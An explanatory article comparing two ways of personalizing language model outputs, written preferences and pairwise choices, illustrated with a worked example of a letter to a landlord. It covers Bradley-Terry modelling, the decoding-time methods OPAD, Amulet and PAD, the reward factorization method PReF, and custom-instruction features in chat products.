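# Personalizing AI outputs: written preferences versus a few pairwise choices

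## What a written description and a choice between two answers each tell a model

Personalizing a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, means fitting its answers to one user, so two people who type the same text (the prompt) may get different answers. A system can learn what a user likes in two main ways. The user can describe in ordinary language how the model should answer (a written preference), or look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one (a pairwise comparison).

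Models need written descriptions or pairwise choices from individual users because of how developers train them. Developers collect comparisons from many annotators, people paid to judge answers, and use them all to fit a single reward function, which scores how good an answer is. Then they adjust the model until its answers score well. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such pipelines still learn one reward function for everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that the result suits an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training pushes the model towards directness, and the 40% get answers in a style they don't prefer.

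In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers were curated to express different values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used another model to classify the replies. People's choices varied widely, but the models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive end of the range and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

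Pooling is probably not the only cause. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two model families at successive stages of training. The answers already read like paraphrases of one another after the models had learned to follow instructions, before they were trained on any preference data. So a better reward function may still have only a narrow range of answers to score.

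A new user has supplied no data, and even established users supply little. PRISM is a public dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries described their preferences and rated model answers. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained on data from PRISM participants who had given about 22 comparisons each. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a separate model per user overfits so few comparisons, and a shared model misses individual preferences.

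### One letter, four drafts

Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord, and the model generates a fixed set of four drafts, called the candidate pool. A program then scores each draft on two features, or measured properties, which are brevity and formality. Shorter and more formal letters score higher. The user cares about both features, but twice as much about brevity, so the preference weights, which represent how much each feature matters to this user, are 2 for brevity and 1 for formality.

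| Draft | Brevity | Formality | Reward for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| D | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.9 |

The reward is the weighted sum. For C it is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.6, the highest of the four. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of a personalized reward function, which takes a prompt, an answer and a user, and returns a number. Real systems seldom have features as easy to interpret as these two. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) mostly represent a text answer by 64 coordinates of a learned numerical representation, and individual coordinates need not correspond to anything a user could name.

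People do not always pick the answer with the higher reward. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50. The user picks C over A with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60, and C over D with probability σ(3.5) = 0.97. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, write the same rule as a ratio of strengths. If each draft has strength π = e^r, C beats A with probability π(C) / (π(C) + π(A)). They trace the rule to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it for chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, says his interest came from taste testing, where judging two samples is easier and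 less tiring than judging many.

The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply across pairs. The odds of C over A are about 1.5 to 1 and those of A over B about 2 to 1, so the model sets the odds of C over B at about 3 to 1 without the user comparing the two. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted food and consumer data well, and that where it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. A draft that threatened to withhold rent might cause the same failure here, because the user would react to the threat, and brevity and formality would stop mattering.

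Any probability estimated from a crowd is also ambiguous. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer C and 40 firmly prefer A, the pooled data give the same reward gap, 0.4, as one person who chooses C 60% of the time. Bradley's chapter includes a small example from 1952, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each taster compared each diet with the others ten times. The first taster preferred the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second preferred them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts of 8, 12 and 10 out of 20 look close to indifference, although the tasters disagreed sharply about the first diet.

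### What each input leaves open

Instead of choosing between drafts, the user might write "short, but polite enough for a landlord". This description counts against D, which is long and informal, and against B, which is fairly long, but it doesn't settle whether A or C is better. If brevity has a weight of 2 and formality a weight of 1, C wins. If the weights are 4 and 1, A wins by 2.8 to 2.6, and the description fits that user equally well. The winner changes from C to A when brevity counts 3.3 times as much as formality, and hardly anyone could say whether their own ratio is above or below that.

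The word "enough" also suggests a threshold above which extra politeness gains nothing, but a weighted sum has no thresholds. Politeness is also not the same as formality, since a letter can be formal and rude. A person or a model has to translate the user's words into whatever the system measures.

Now suppose the user writes nothing and picks C over A. Taken at face value, the choice means that the weight on formality is more than 0.3 times the weight on brevity. This excludes the user with weights of 4 and 1, but not someone with weights of −2 and 1, who likes long letters and would be happiest with B. The written sentence would have excluded that person. A second choice, C over B, also does so, and the two choices together imply that C is the best of the four. But this reasoning assumes that the user chooses without error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user with weights of 2 and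 1 makes both choices with probability 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%.

A comparison also gives the model no information about answers that weren't offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between an apple and a banana but wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. In their data, when a model generated four answers to a prompt in the ordinary way, 60–80% of the time none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). If our letter-writer wants a touch of humour that all four drafts lack, they can ask for it in a written description, but not by choosing among the drafts.

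One argument for comparisons is that people can often recognize what they want before they can define it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that reward functions are hard to design partly because the user has "only an implicit understanding of the task objective". They proposed learning the function from interaction with the user. Studies of real users, discussed later, offer evidence on how well people's words and choices reflect what they want.

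Some methods take the numerical weights themselves as input, instead of words or choices. Pădurean and colleagues list weights over predefined objectives as a separate kind of input, beside text and comparisons. An early example is *Rewarded soups* (2023), in which developers fine-tune copies of one model on different rewards, then blend the copies' internal parameters in the desired proportions. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes such reward vectors, like written text, as explicit preferences because the user specifies them directly. For the letter, the user would enter 2 for brevity and 1 for formality. The system doesn't have to infer the weights, but the developer must have chosen the objectives beforehand, and the user must know how much a unit of formality matters to them.

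### Stated and revealed preference

The contrast between words and choices is older than language models. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson sought to base a theory of consumer demand on purchases instead of utility, which nobody could measure with much certainty. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. Economists contrast this with stated preference, which people report when asked.

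By that standard, a click on draft C is weak evidence. A shopper gives up money to buy something, and so has a reason to choose carefully. A user gives up nothing by picking a draft, and can skim both letters, click and then ask for a third. Someone about to send the letter has some reason to read closely, but a paid annotator has less. For this reason, economists often class hypothetical choices in a questionnaire as stated preferences, even though the respondent picks an option instead of describing a preference. Language model researchers generally use "revealed preference" more loosely, for anything inferred from choices.

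The choices of Samuelson's shopper also give only an order of baskets, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses inconsistency in a user's choices to estimate the distances between items as well. A user who picks C over A six times in ten implies a gap of 0.4, and one who does so 97 times in 100 implies a gap of about 3.5. If the user always picks C, the estimated gap grows without limit. Hamilton and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In practice nobody asks a user about the same two letters ten times, so methods that fit weights pool the evidence from different pairs. This works only to the extent that the same features drive the choice in each pair.

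### Finding the best answer, learning weights, predicting choices

Researchers use comparisons to find the best answer to the current prompt, to learn weights they can reuse on later prompts, or to predict which answer the user will pick next. These purposes are easy to confuse, but a method that succeeds at one may not succeed at another.

Finding the best answer is the least demanding goal in one respect, because rough estimates of the weights are often enough. Draft C is the best of the four for any user who likes both qualities and weighs brevity between about 0.43 and 3.3 times as heavily as formality, so a system that wrongly estimated both weights as 1 would still choose C for that user. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) analyzes the general case, in which a learner tries options with noisy rewards to identify the best one in as few trials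 as possible. The ideal strategy reduces uncertainty only along the directions that separate the best option from its rivals, especially where the gap is small, rather than estimating all the weights equally well. Pădurean and colleagues apply this goal to language models, and *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) likewise treats personalization as selection among answers that the model already produces.

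Weights that will be reused have to be more accurate than that. Suppose the same user next wants a note to a colleague, and the candidates score (0.9, −0.5) and (0.1, 0.6). The true weights of 2 and 1 give the shorter note the higher reward, 1.3 to 0.8. The estimated weights of 1 and 1 give the more formal note the higher reward, 0.7 to 0.4, so the error that did no harm with the landlord now produces the wrong note. (This assumes that the user's tastes are the same for the landlord and the colleague, which they may not be.) *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a further complication with learned features. They can be mixed into new features, and the weights adjusted to match, without changing any reward. The individual weights therefore have no fixed meaning, although the reward function they produce together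 does.

Prediction depends on the scale of the weights as well as their direction. Weights of 20 and 10 rank every pool of answers the same way as 2 and 1, but the predicted chance of choosing C over A rises from 60% to 98%. Prediction can also succeed without knowledge of the individual, since almost everyone will reject a bad enough draft. Eldagla and colleagues tested how much individual knowledge helps predict real people's choices. They split each user's weights into a part common to all users and a personal deviation. They fitted both to data from 200 participants in Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons collected by Zhang and colleagues. The fitted model predicted about 67% of unseen choices, compared with 64% for a general reward model. Removing every personal deviation changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Personal deviations gave no reliable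 gain on PRISM either.

That result shows that a respectable prediction score can come entirely from what users have in common, but it does not show that people want the same things. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, their method recovered it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the method could have missed a real preference that was weaker or that their features encoded differently.

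A reward model that predicts people's choices well may also be a poor guide for writing. Rezk and colleagues compared how well several reward models predicted PRISM participants' choices with how well they worked in decoding-time steering, which changes the probabilities of a model's next words while it writes. To measure steering, they checked whether the steered model gave higher scores to the answers people had preferred. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.17 to 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward model fitted to everyone's data, with no personal component, predicted 78% of the choices, more than any personalized method. In another test, they had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared these with the researchers' own titles. Methods whose accuracy in picking out the researcher's own title differed by 20 percentage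 points wrote titles of almost the same quality.

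## The case for asking users to describe what they want

A user who wants a short, polite letter can say so, and the description affects the first draft. The system doesn't have to generate alternatives for the user to read and compare, and it needs no record of what other people liked. If later letters come out too curt, the user can find the responsible sentence in the description and change it.

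A written description can also carry more information than a choice between two answers. A choice has only two possible outcomes, so even an error-free one can at best halve the possibilities. Suppose a system needs to know whether someone wants more or less of ten unrelated qualities, such as humour, jargon and bullet points. Telling apart the 1,024 possible combinations takes at least ten choices. A short paragraph can specify all ten preferences. It can also add a fact that no pair of drafts would reveal, such as that the tenant has already phoned the landlord twice.

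### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest way to use a description is to put it in the prompt with the user's question. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Developers have already trained models to follow instructions, so a new description works as soon as the user saves it. Xie and colleagues see this as the method's main attraction for personalization, since user profiles are often new or still changing.

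The large chat products all accept written preferences. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that custom instructions cover what ChatGPT should know about the user and how it should respond. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these instructions take effect immediately in all chats. Users on the Free and Go plans can save up to 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, and users on other plans can save up to 5,000 characters. For developers who want a similar effect in their own programs, OpenAI recommends the system message, a block of text that comes before the conversation.

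Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists account-wide instructions, project-specific instructions, and styles, which control tone and format. Google keeps one set of instructions for the Gemini app and another for Gmail, Docs and its other office programs. For the app, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests sentences such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". For the office programs, users can save up to 1,000 instructions, according to *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*. They can do this on a settings page or in a chat, by writing, for example, "From now on, always use short sentences". *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announced in September that these instructions, at first limited to Docs, would also apply in Drive, Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail.

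All of these settings let users inspect what they wrote and withdraw an instruction by deleting one sentence. Under each answer, Google also lists the saved instructions that Gemini used, although it warns that this label is occasionally wrong in the Gemini app. Inferred preferences are harder to remove. Google's Personal Intelligence feature draws on past chats and on connected services such as Gmail and YouTube. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini has picked up from one of those services to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the service, because Gemini may still find it if they do only one.

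### Steering by the difference a description makes

A model may follow a user's description only partly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed OPAD for this case in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*. They assume that the model can already write the answer the user wants, and that the description moves it in the right direction but not far enough. OPAD measures how the description changes the model's predictions and then exaggerates that change.

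A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token, OPAD runs the model twice, once with the description and once without. Let x be the prompt, c the description, y_t the token at position t, y_<t the text before it, and π the model's probability. The reward is

r = Σ (t′ = t−1 to t) log [ π(y_t′ | x, c, y_<t′) / π(y_t′ | x, y_<t′) ]

and the steered probability of the next token is

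p(y_t | x, c, y_<t) = (1/Z) · π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) · exp(r/β).

Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and a larger β means weaker steering. The second formula solves an optimization problem. It gives the probabilities that earn the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of β times their distance from the model's ordinary predictions with the description. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.)

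The reward adds up two terms, one for the current token and one for the token before it. The model has already written the earlier token, so that term is the same for every candidate and cancels out in the rescaling. OPAD therefore takes each token's probability with the description and multiplies it by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. The ratio is the token's probability with the description divided by its probability without it.

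Take the first word of the letter to the landlord, with "short, but polite enough for a landlord" as the description:

| First word | Without description | With description | Ratio | Steered, β = 1 | Steered, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Dear | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Any other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

With β at 1, the products are 0.025, 1.6 and 0.5, and dividing each by their total of 2.125 gives the probabilities in the table. Zhu and colleagues set β to 1 for general tasks such as summarizing. For personalized tasks they set it to 2, which replaces each ratio with its square root.

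In this example, the model would probably have opened with "Dear" from the description alone. Steering changes the outcome when a description makes a word more likely but not the most likely. Suppose the description lowered "Hi" from 0.70 to 0.45 and raised "Dear" from 0.10 to 0.35. Without steering, a model that always picks the most likely word, as in the OPAD experiments, would still begin with "Hi", while OPAD would begin with "Dear" at either value of β.

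Because of this formula, OPAD also cannot work without text. If the user supplies no description, the two runs of the model are identical, so every ratio is 1, every reward is 0, and the output is the model's ordinary answer. A click on draft C doesn't provide a second set of probabilities, so someone would first have to turn the click into words.

Zhu and colleagues tested personalization by asking models to answer in one of four roles, among them a poet and a talk-show host. They compared OPAD with simply putting the role description in the same model's prompt, and had another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge which answer suited the role better. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, OPAD won 56% of the comparisons, lost 7.5% and tied the rest. Its win rate fell to 46.5% on a model with 13 billion parameters and 39.5% on one with 33 billion, which Zhu and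 colleagues attribute to larger models already following instructions well. The strongest models of 2026 follow instructions far better than Vicuna did, so OPAD may add little to them.

On general helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, OPAD's lead over plain prompting on Vicuna-7B was smaller, at 35.8% versus 23.5%. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the earlier token's term from the reward, OPAD's win rate fell to 30.3%, which is puzzling because, under the published formula, both versions should write identical answers. Either the code does something that the formula leaves out, or the measured win rate varies by that much from one run to the next.

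The exact formula may not matter much. Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which adds a multiple of the difference between the two probabilities instead of multiplying by their ratio. In the role test, OPAD beat it by only 39.5% to 35.6% on the 7-billion-parameter model and by 30.5% to 29.5% on the largest. Most of the improvement over plain prompting therefore seems to come from exaggerating the description's effect. Either rule takes about twice as long as plain prompting because the model runs twice for each token.

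Amulet, a method by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, uses the same difference but applies it repeatedly before choosing each token. It treats the choice as a small optimization problem of its own. Let π_base be the model's probabilities without the description and π_1 its probabilities with it. In round t, each candidate token a receives the score

u_t(a) = α (log π_t(a) − log π_base(a))

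and the probabilities for the next round are

π_(t+1)(a) ∝ exp { [ η Σ (i = 1 to t) u_i(a) + λ η t log π_1(a) + log π_t(a) ] / (t λ η + 1) }.

Here t counts rounds spent on a single token, not positions in the text. α sets how strongly each score affects the result, λ keeps the result close to π_1, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Zhang, Bai and colleagues set α and λ to 2 and η to 10. Because the formula gives each update directly, without a search, many rounds add little computing time.

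With those settings, the first update multiplies π_1 by the ratio of π_1 to π_base, raised to the power 20/21. This is almost the same as OPAD with β at 1, and it gives "Hi" a probability of 0.01, "Dear" 0.74 and the other words 0.25. But each later round recalculates the difference from the updated probabilities. "Dear" rises to 0.86 after the second update and 0.93 after the fourth, and passes 0.99 well before the fortieth. Most experimental runs scored best with 40 to 80 rounds and then got worse. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect over-fitting, because the score only approximates what the user wants.

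In principle the Amulet framework could use a different score, including one from interaction with a person, but the version Zhang, Bai and colleagues built depends on text, for the same reason as OPAD. They contrast Amulet, whose users state their preferences directly, with recommendation systems, which have to infer them.

The Amulet paper tested its method on four open models, four sets of questions and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting), which makes 64 combinations. A reward model, ArmoRM-8B, rated how well each answer followed instructions. Amulet scored highest in 75% of the combinations. Linear Alignment, an earlier method that makes a single adjustment toward the described preference, scored highest in 20%, and putting the description in the prompt alone did so in 2%.

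The size of the gain depended heavily on the model. When Llama-3.1-8B had to be creative, it averaged 0.33 without a description, 0.34 with the description in the prompt and 0.56 with Amulet. When Qwen2-7B had to be verbose, the averages were 0.31, 0.32 and 0.30, so Amulet did slightly worse than no personalization. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers, and it favoured Amulet over every baseline. Even on "concise", its weakest preference by this measure, Amulet beat Linear Alignment 61.7% of the time.

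### Training a reward model to read descriptions

OPAD and Amulet rely on the writing model's own reading of the description. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, instead train a separate reward model to interpret it. The reward for a possible next token is

R(p, s, a) = w_p · φ(s, a)

where p is the description, s the prompt and the text so far, a the candidate token, φ its features and w_p the preference weights. This is the weighted sum from the example of the four drafts, except that it scores a single token instead of a finished letter. A trained network calculates the weights from the description. It therefore has to decide how much brevity and how much formality "short, but polite enough" asks for.

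To train the reward model, Chen and colleagues took public datasets of answer pairs in which one answer counts as better, and placed an artificial statement of preference before each prompt. They used the Bradley-Terry model to train the system to give the better answer a higher total reward. The reward model first learns general features while the weights stay fixed. The features are then held fixed while one added layer learns to turn descriptions into weights. The features are log-ratios, log [π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)], which measure how much more likely a token is under the trained reward model (π_θ) than under the original copy (π_ref).

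When a user asks for something, the base model, which does the writing and needs no retraining, proposes its ten likeliest next tokens. PAD picks the one with the highest value of

β w_p · log [ π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] + log π_LM(a | s)

where π_LM is the base model's probability. In this formula a larger β means stronger steering, the reverse of OPAD.

In the letter example, suppose there are only two features, brevity and formality, and the network converts the description into weights of 2 and 1. "Hi" scores 0.2 on brevity and −0.5 on formality, while "Dear" scores 0 and 1.5. Without the description, their probabilities were 0.40 and 0.10, which have logarithms of −0.92 and −2.30. With β at 1, "Hi" totals 2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.5) − 0.92 = −1.02 and "Dear" totals 2 × 0 + 1 × 1.5 − 2.30 = −0.80, so PAD writes "Dear".

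Chen and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred personalized answers to the base model's unpersonalized ones. On the P-Soups prompts, with one objective at a time (helpful, harmless or humorous), PAD won 84% of the time and a plain description in the prompt won 78%. With all three objectives at once, PAD won 78% and the description 76%. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, PAD led 80% to 75% with one objective and 69% to 60% with all three. PAD did worst on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 with all three objectives active, where GPT-4 judged its answers more helpful than the base model's only 43% of the time. PAD took two to three times as long as ordinary generation and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

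These gains over simply telling the model what to do are modest, and PAD gives up one advantage of written preferences because it needs many comparisons before it can serve its first user. But one reward model can steer many base models. Chen and colleagues attached the same one to four other base models without retraining it, and GPT-4 preferred the steered answers 75% to 85% of the time. PAD also won more often than plain prompting did on eight preferences built from qualities absent from its training, such as expert or creative writing. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse PAD can do on a new preference, but the bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights from training, so it guarantees little for a user with very unusual tastes.

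PAD is also harder to correct. The user can still read and edit the description, but the network converts it into thousands of unlabeled weights. Someone who gets stiff letters after asking for polite ones cannot tell by looking at them whether the network derived the wrong weights from "polite" or the base model wrote badly.

### What a written preference takes for granted

In the OPAD, Amulet and PAD experiments, researchers rather than users supplied the preference descriptions, and language models or reward models judged the answers. In OPAD's role test, for example, the researchers told the judge the role and asked which answer fitted it better. This measures how closely an answer follows a description. An answer can follow a description exactly and still disappoint the person who wrote it, depending on whether several assumptions about that person hold.

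All three methods assume that users know what they want. Zhu and colleagues make this a formal condition, since their argument for moving the model away from its unprompted answer holds only if the description matches the answers the user would really prefer. An answer far from the ordinary one isn't necessarily better. "My most esteemed Sir" is a long way from "Hi", for example, and only the description determines whether the model should move in that direction. But a user may believe they like short letters and then find them rude when they read them. The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistaken choices, but prompting, OPAD, Amulet and PAD make no such allowance for mistaken descriptions.

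Users must also be able to put what they want into words. Pădurean and colleagues, who favour comparisons, object that for complex tastes this can be "cognitively demanding and imprecise". This is consistent with the low user burden they assign to PAD, OPAD and Amulet in their survey of methods, because that rating counts rounds of interaction and not the effort of composing the text. A phrase like "friendly but not chummy" takes seconds to type but may take much longer to think of, and some people will settle for the less precise "friendly".

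Some products reduce how much users have to describe in words. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes controls that let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, alongside their written instructions. Anthropic lets users create a style from samples of their own writing, which could capture a tone they cannot name. Neither approach removes the difficulty of describing a preference, because OpenAI's controls cover only the qualities it has listed, and people do not always want to read the kind of prose they write.

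A saved instruction also requires foresight, because the user writes it before knowing which prompts it will apply to. One of Google's sample instructions is "Always summarize my files in bullet points". That works well for a budget but badly for a short story. OpenAI says it uses data from custom instructions partly to teach its models to apply them "without overdoing it", which suggests that models sometimes apply them where they don't belong. Project instructions apply more narrowly, but the user has to write a new set for each project.

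People need less foresight if they can add to their description after seeing a draft. Our tenant may not realize that the letter shouldn't threaten to withhold rent until they read a draft that does. They can then add a sentence and ask again. This is a strength of text, because one remark names the fault and corrects it. The user does have to read a failed answer first, as they would when comparing drafts. Alternatively, the model can interview the user before it writes, which combines features of both kinds of input.

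Finally, the user and the model have to mean the same thing by the same word. OPAD and Amulet define "concise" only by how it changes the model's predictions. If a model associates "polite" with flowery language, a letter written with steering will be much more flowery than one written from a plain prompt. When Zhu and colleagues strengthened OPAD's steering in the role test by lowering β from 2 to 0.5, wins fell from 55.5% to 39% and losses rose from 7.3% to 48.8%. They also warn that strictly following a description can make answers formulaic.

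A language model is a poor check on this assumption, because it may interpret a word as the writing model does and not as the user does. Automatic judges also disagree with one another. Amulet did worse on "verbose" than on "concise" by ArmoRM's scores, but better by GPT-4o's verdicts. A user who asks for a concise letter and gets three paragraphs can replace the word with "under 80 words", which is much harder to misunderstand. If "polite" fails, they can only try other adjectives or give an example.

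## The case for inferring preferences from choices

A user who can't explain what "polite" should mean can usually pick which of two letters they would rather send. They are comparing finished texts, so they and the model don't have to mean the same thing by any word. Bradley's tasters could likewise prefer one piece of pork to another without describing the flavour of either. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about numerical weights. Tastes can be "difficult to articulate", so few users could say what weights they want, but a system can infer the weights from their choices.

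Choices also make users trade off qualities they like. In a written preference, a user can ask for a letter that is short, formal, warm and thorough, although these qualities compete. Suppose two tenants both write "short and formal", but the first has the weights from the earlier example, 2 for brevity and 1 for formality, while the second has weights of 0.5 and 2.

| Draft | Brevity | Formality | Reward, first tenant | Reward, second tenant |
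|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| D | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −1.35 |

The two tenants' descriptions are identical, but draft C is best for the first and draft B for the second. If a system asks each tenant to choose between A, the shortest draft, and B, the most formal, the first picks A with probability 0.67 and the second picks B with probability 0.89. A single choice can mislead, but it gives direct evidence of how the tenant weighs brevity against formality, which the description leaves open.

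*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a game to show what a system can gain by learning each person's preferences. In each round, a player picks one of two answers, and a random user either rewards it or doesn't. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers the first answer. A player who knows only E[z], the average of z over users, earns max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) per round. A player who knows each user's z earns E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is always at least as much.

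Suppose 60% of users choose a direct answer 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 20% of the time. Always giving the direct answer matches the user's choice 62% of the time, while giving each user the answer their group usually chooses matches it 86% of the time. But if the second group chose the direct answer 60% of the time, both approaches would match the user's choice 78% of the time. Knowing the user helps only when some users usually choose one answer and others usually choose the other.

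### Why one reward model per user fails

A few choices are too little data to train a separate reward model for each user, which would be the obvious way to learn individual tastes. Even a small reward model has hundreds of millions of parameters, and a new user may provide only ten choices. Training only the last layer still leaves too many weights to fit. Bose and colleagues represent each answer by 4,096 numbers, so a separate weighted sum for each user would need 4,096 weights. In their test on PRISM, each new user supplied about four choices for fitting. Countless sets of weights would fit four choices perfectly but give different predictions for a fifth.

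Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested personalization with simulated users in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. A model trained on one user's choices alone needed more than 500 of them to reach its full performance. Their method, PReF, did equally well with about one twenty-fifth as many.

PReF needs fewer choices from each user because it assumes that people differ in only a few ways. If earlier users who liked short letters also liked short notes, a new user's choice between two letters is also evidence about which notes they would like. Online shops and film services have long used this idea to make recommendations, and Bose and colleagues trace their method to that tradition.

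The table below shows the reward gaps for three tenants on three pairs of answers. Two pairs come from the landlord's letter and one from the earlier note to a colleague. A positive number means the tenant prefers the first answer in the pair.

| Tenant | Weights (brevity, formality) | A over B | C over B | Shorter note over more formal note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
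| Second | 0.5, 2 | −2.1 | −0.25 | −1.8 |
| Third | 1.25, 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.43 | −0.65 |

The third tenant's weights are halfway between those of the other two, so every gap in the third row is halfway between the other two tenants' gaps. This would still hold with a thousand more columns. With two features, two numbers determine a tenant's whole row.

### How PReF learns the features and the weights

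PReF works in the opposite direction. It starts with many users' choices and looks for a small number of features that could have produced them. Its reward for user i, prompt x and answer y is

r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y) = Σ (j = 1 to J) λ_i^j φ^j(x, y).

All users share the J base reward functions φ, and λ_i holds user i's preference weights. This is the same weighted sum as in the letter example, except that nobody names features such as brevity or formality in advance. A neural network computes the base functions from the text.

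Training begins with a matrix A that has one row per user and one column per pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the user chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. PReF assumes that the Bradley-Terry model generated these entries, with probabilities

P = σ(ΛᵀΦ),

where Λ contains every user's weights and Φ contains, for every pair, the difference between the two answers' features.

The formula multiplies Λ by Φ, and both are unknown. Training from random values can easily produce a poor solution, and the results vary from run to run. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with a singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a table into patterns and ranks them by strength. Each pattern assigns one number to every user and one to every pair. In a table of tenants, one strong pattern might separate people who like short letters from people who like long ones, and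 also distinguish the pairs whose letters differ most in length.

Keeping the J strongest patterns gives A ≈ UΣVᵀ. PReF uses this factorization to set its starting weights, Λ = UΣ^(1/2) (one row per user at this point), and its starting features, Φ = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ. The network then learns to predict these features from the text, so it can also score answers nobody has judged.

The zeros and ones in A are only a rough substitute for probabilities. In the second stage, PReF adjusts the network and the weights together to make the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. It also penalizes large values of λ, because different combinations of features and weights can produce the same rewards, and their values could otherwise become extreme. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed either the penalty or the decomposition, results varied more between runs.

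A new user arrives after all this is finished. The features stay fixed, and PReF has to find only the J weights that maximize

Σ_s log σ(λ · d_s) − (β/2) ‖λ‖²,

where d_s is the features of the answer the user chose in comparison s minus those of the one they rejected, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is an ordinary logistic regression. It has a single best solution, which a computer finds in a fraction of a second.

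For example, suppose the second tenant picks B over A, B over C and C over D. With β at 1, the regression estimates weights of about −0.1 for brevity and 0.8 for formality. These weights correctly rank B first. They also imply a slight dislike of short letters, which is wrong, and the system would need more choices to correct it. (PReF asks about pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain, instead of choosing them at random.)

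The fitted reward function only scores answers. To produce an answer, Shenfeld and colleagues either had a model write several candidates and picked the highest-scoring one, or used decoding-time steering.

### How well PReF worked

The first test used a dataset called Attributes, in which GPT-4o played 84 users. Each user had two traits out of seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. All 84 judged the same 100 pairs of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained three methods on these data and tested them on new simulated users:

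| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL and PAL are earlier methods, explained below. The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. The main text describes them as AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a model predicts choices, where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%. The table's caption describes them as win rates over unpersonalized answers. The main text is probably right, because it describes testing the three methods on unseen pairs. A win rate would also require VPL and PAL to produce answers, and the paper doesn't explain how they would have done so.

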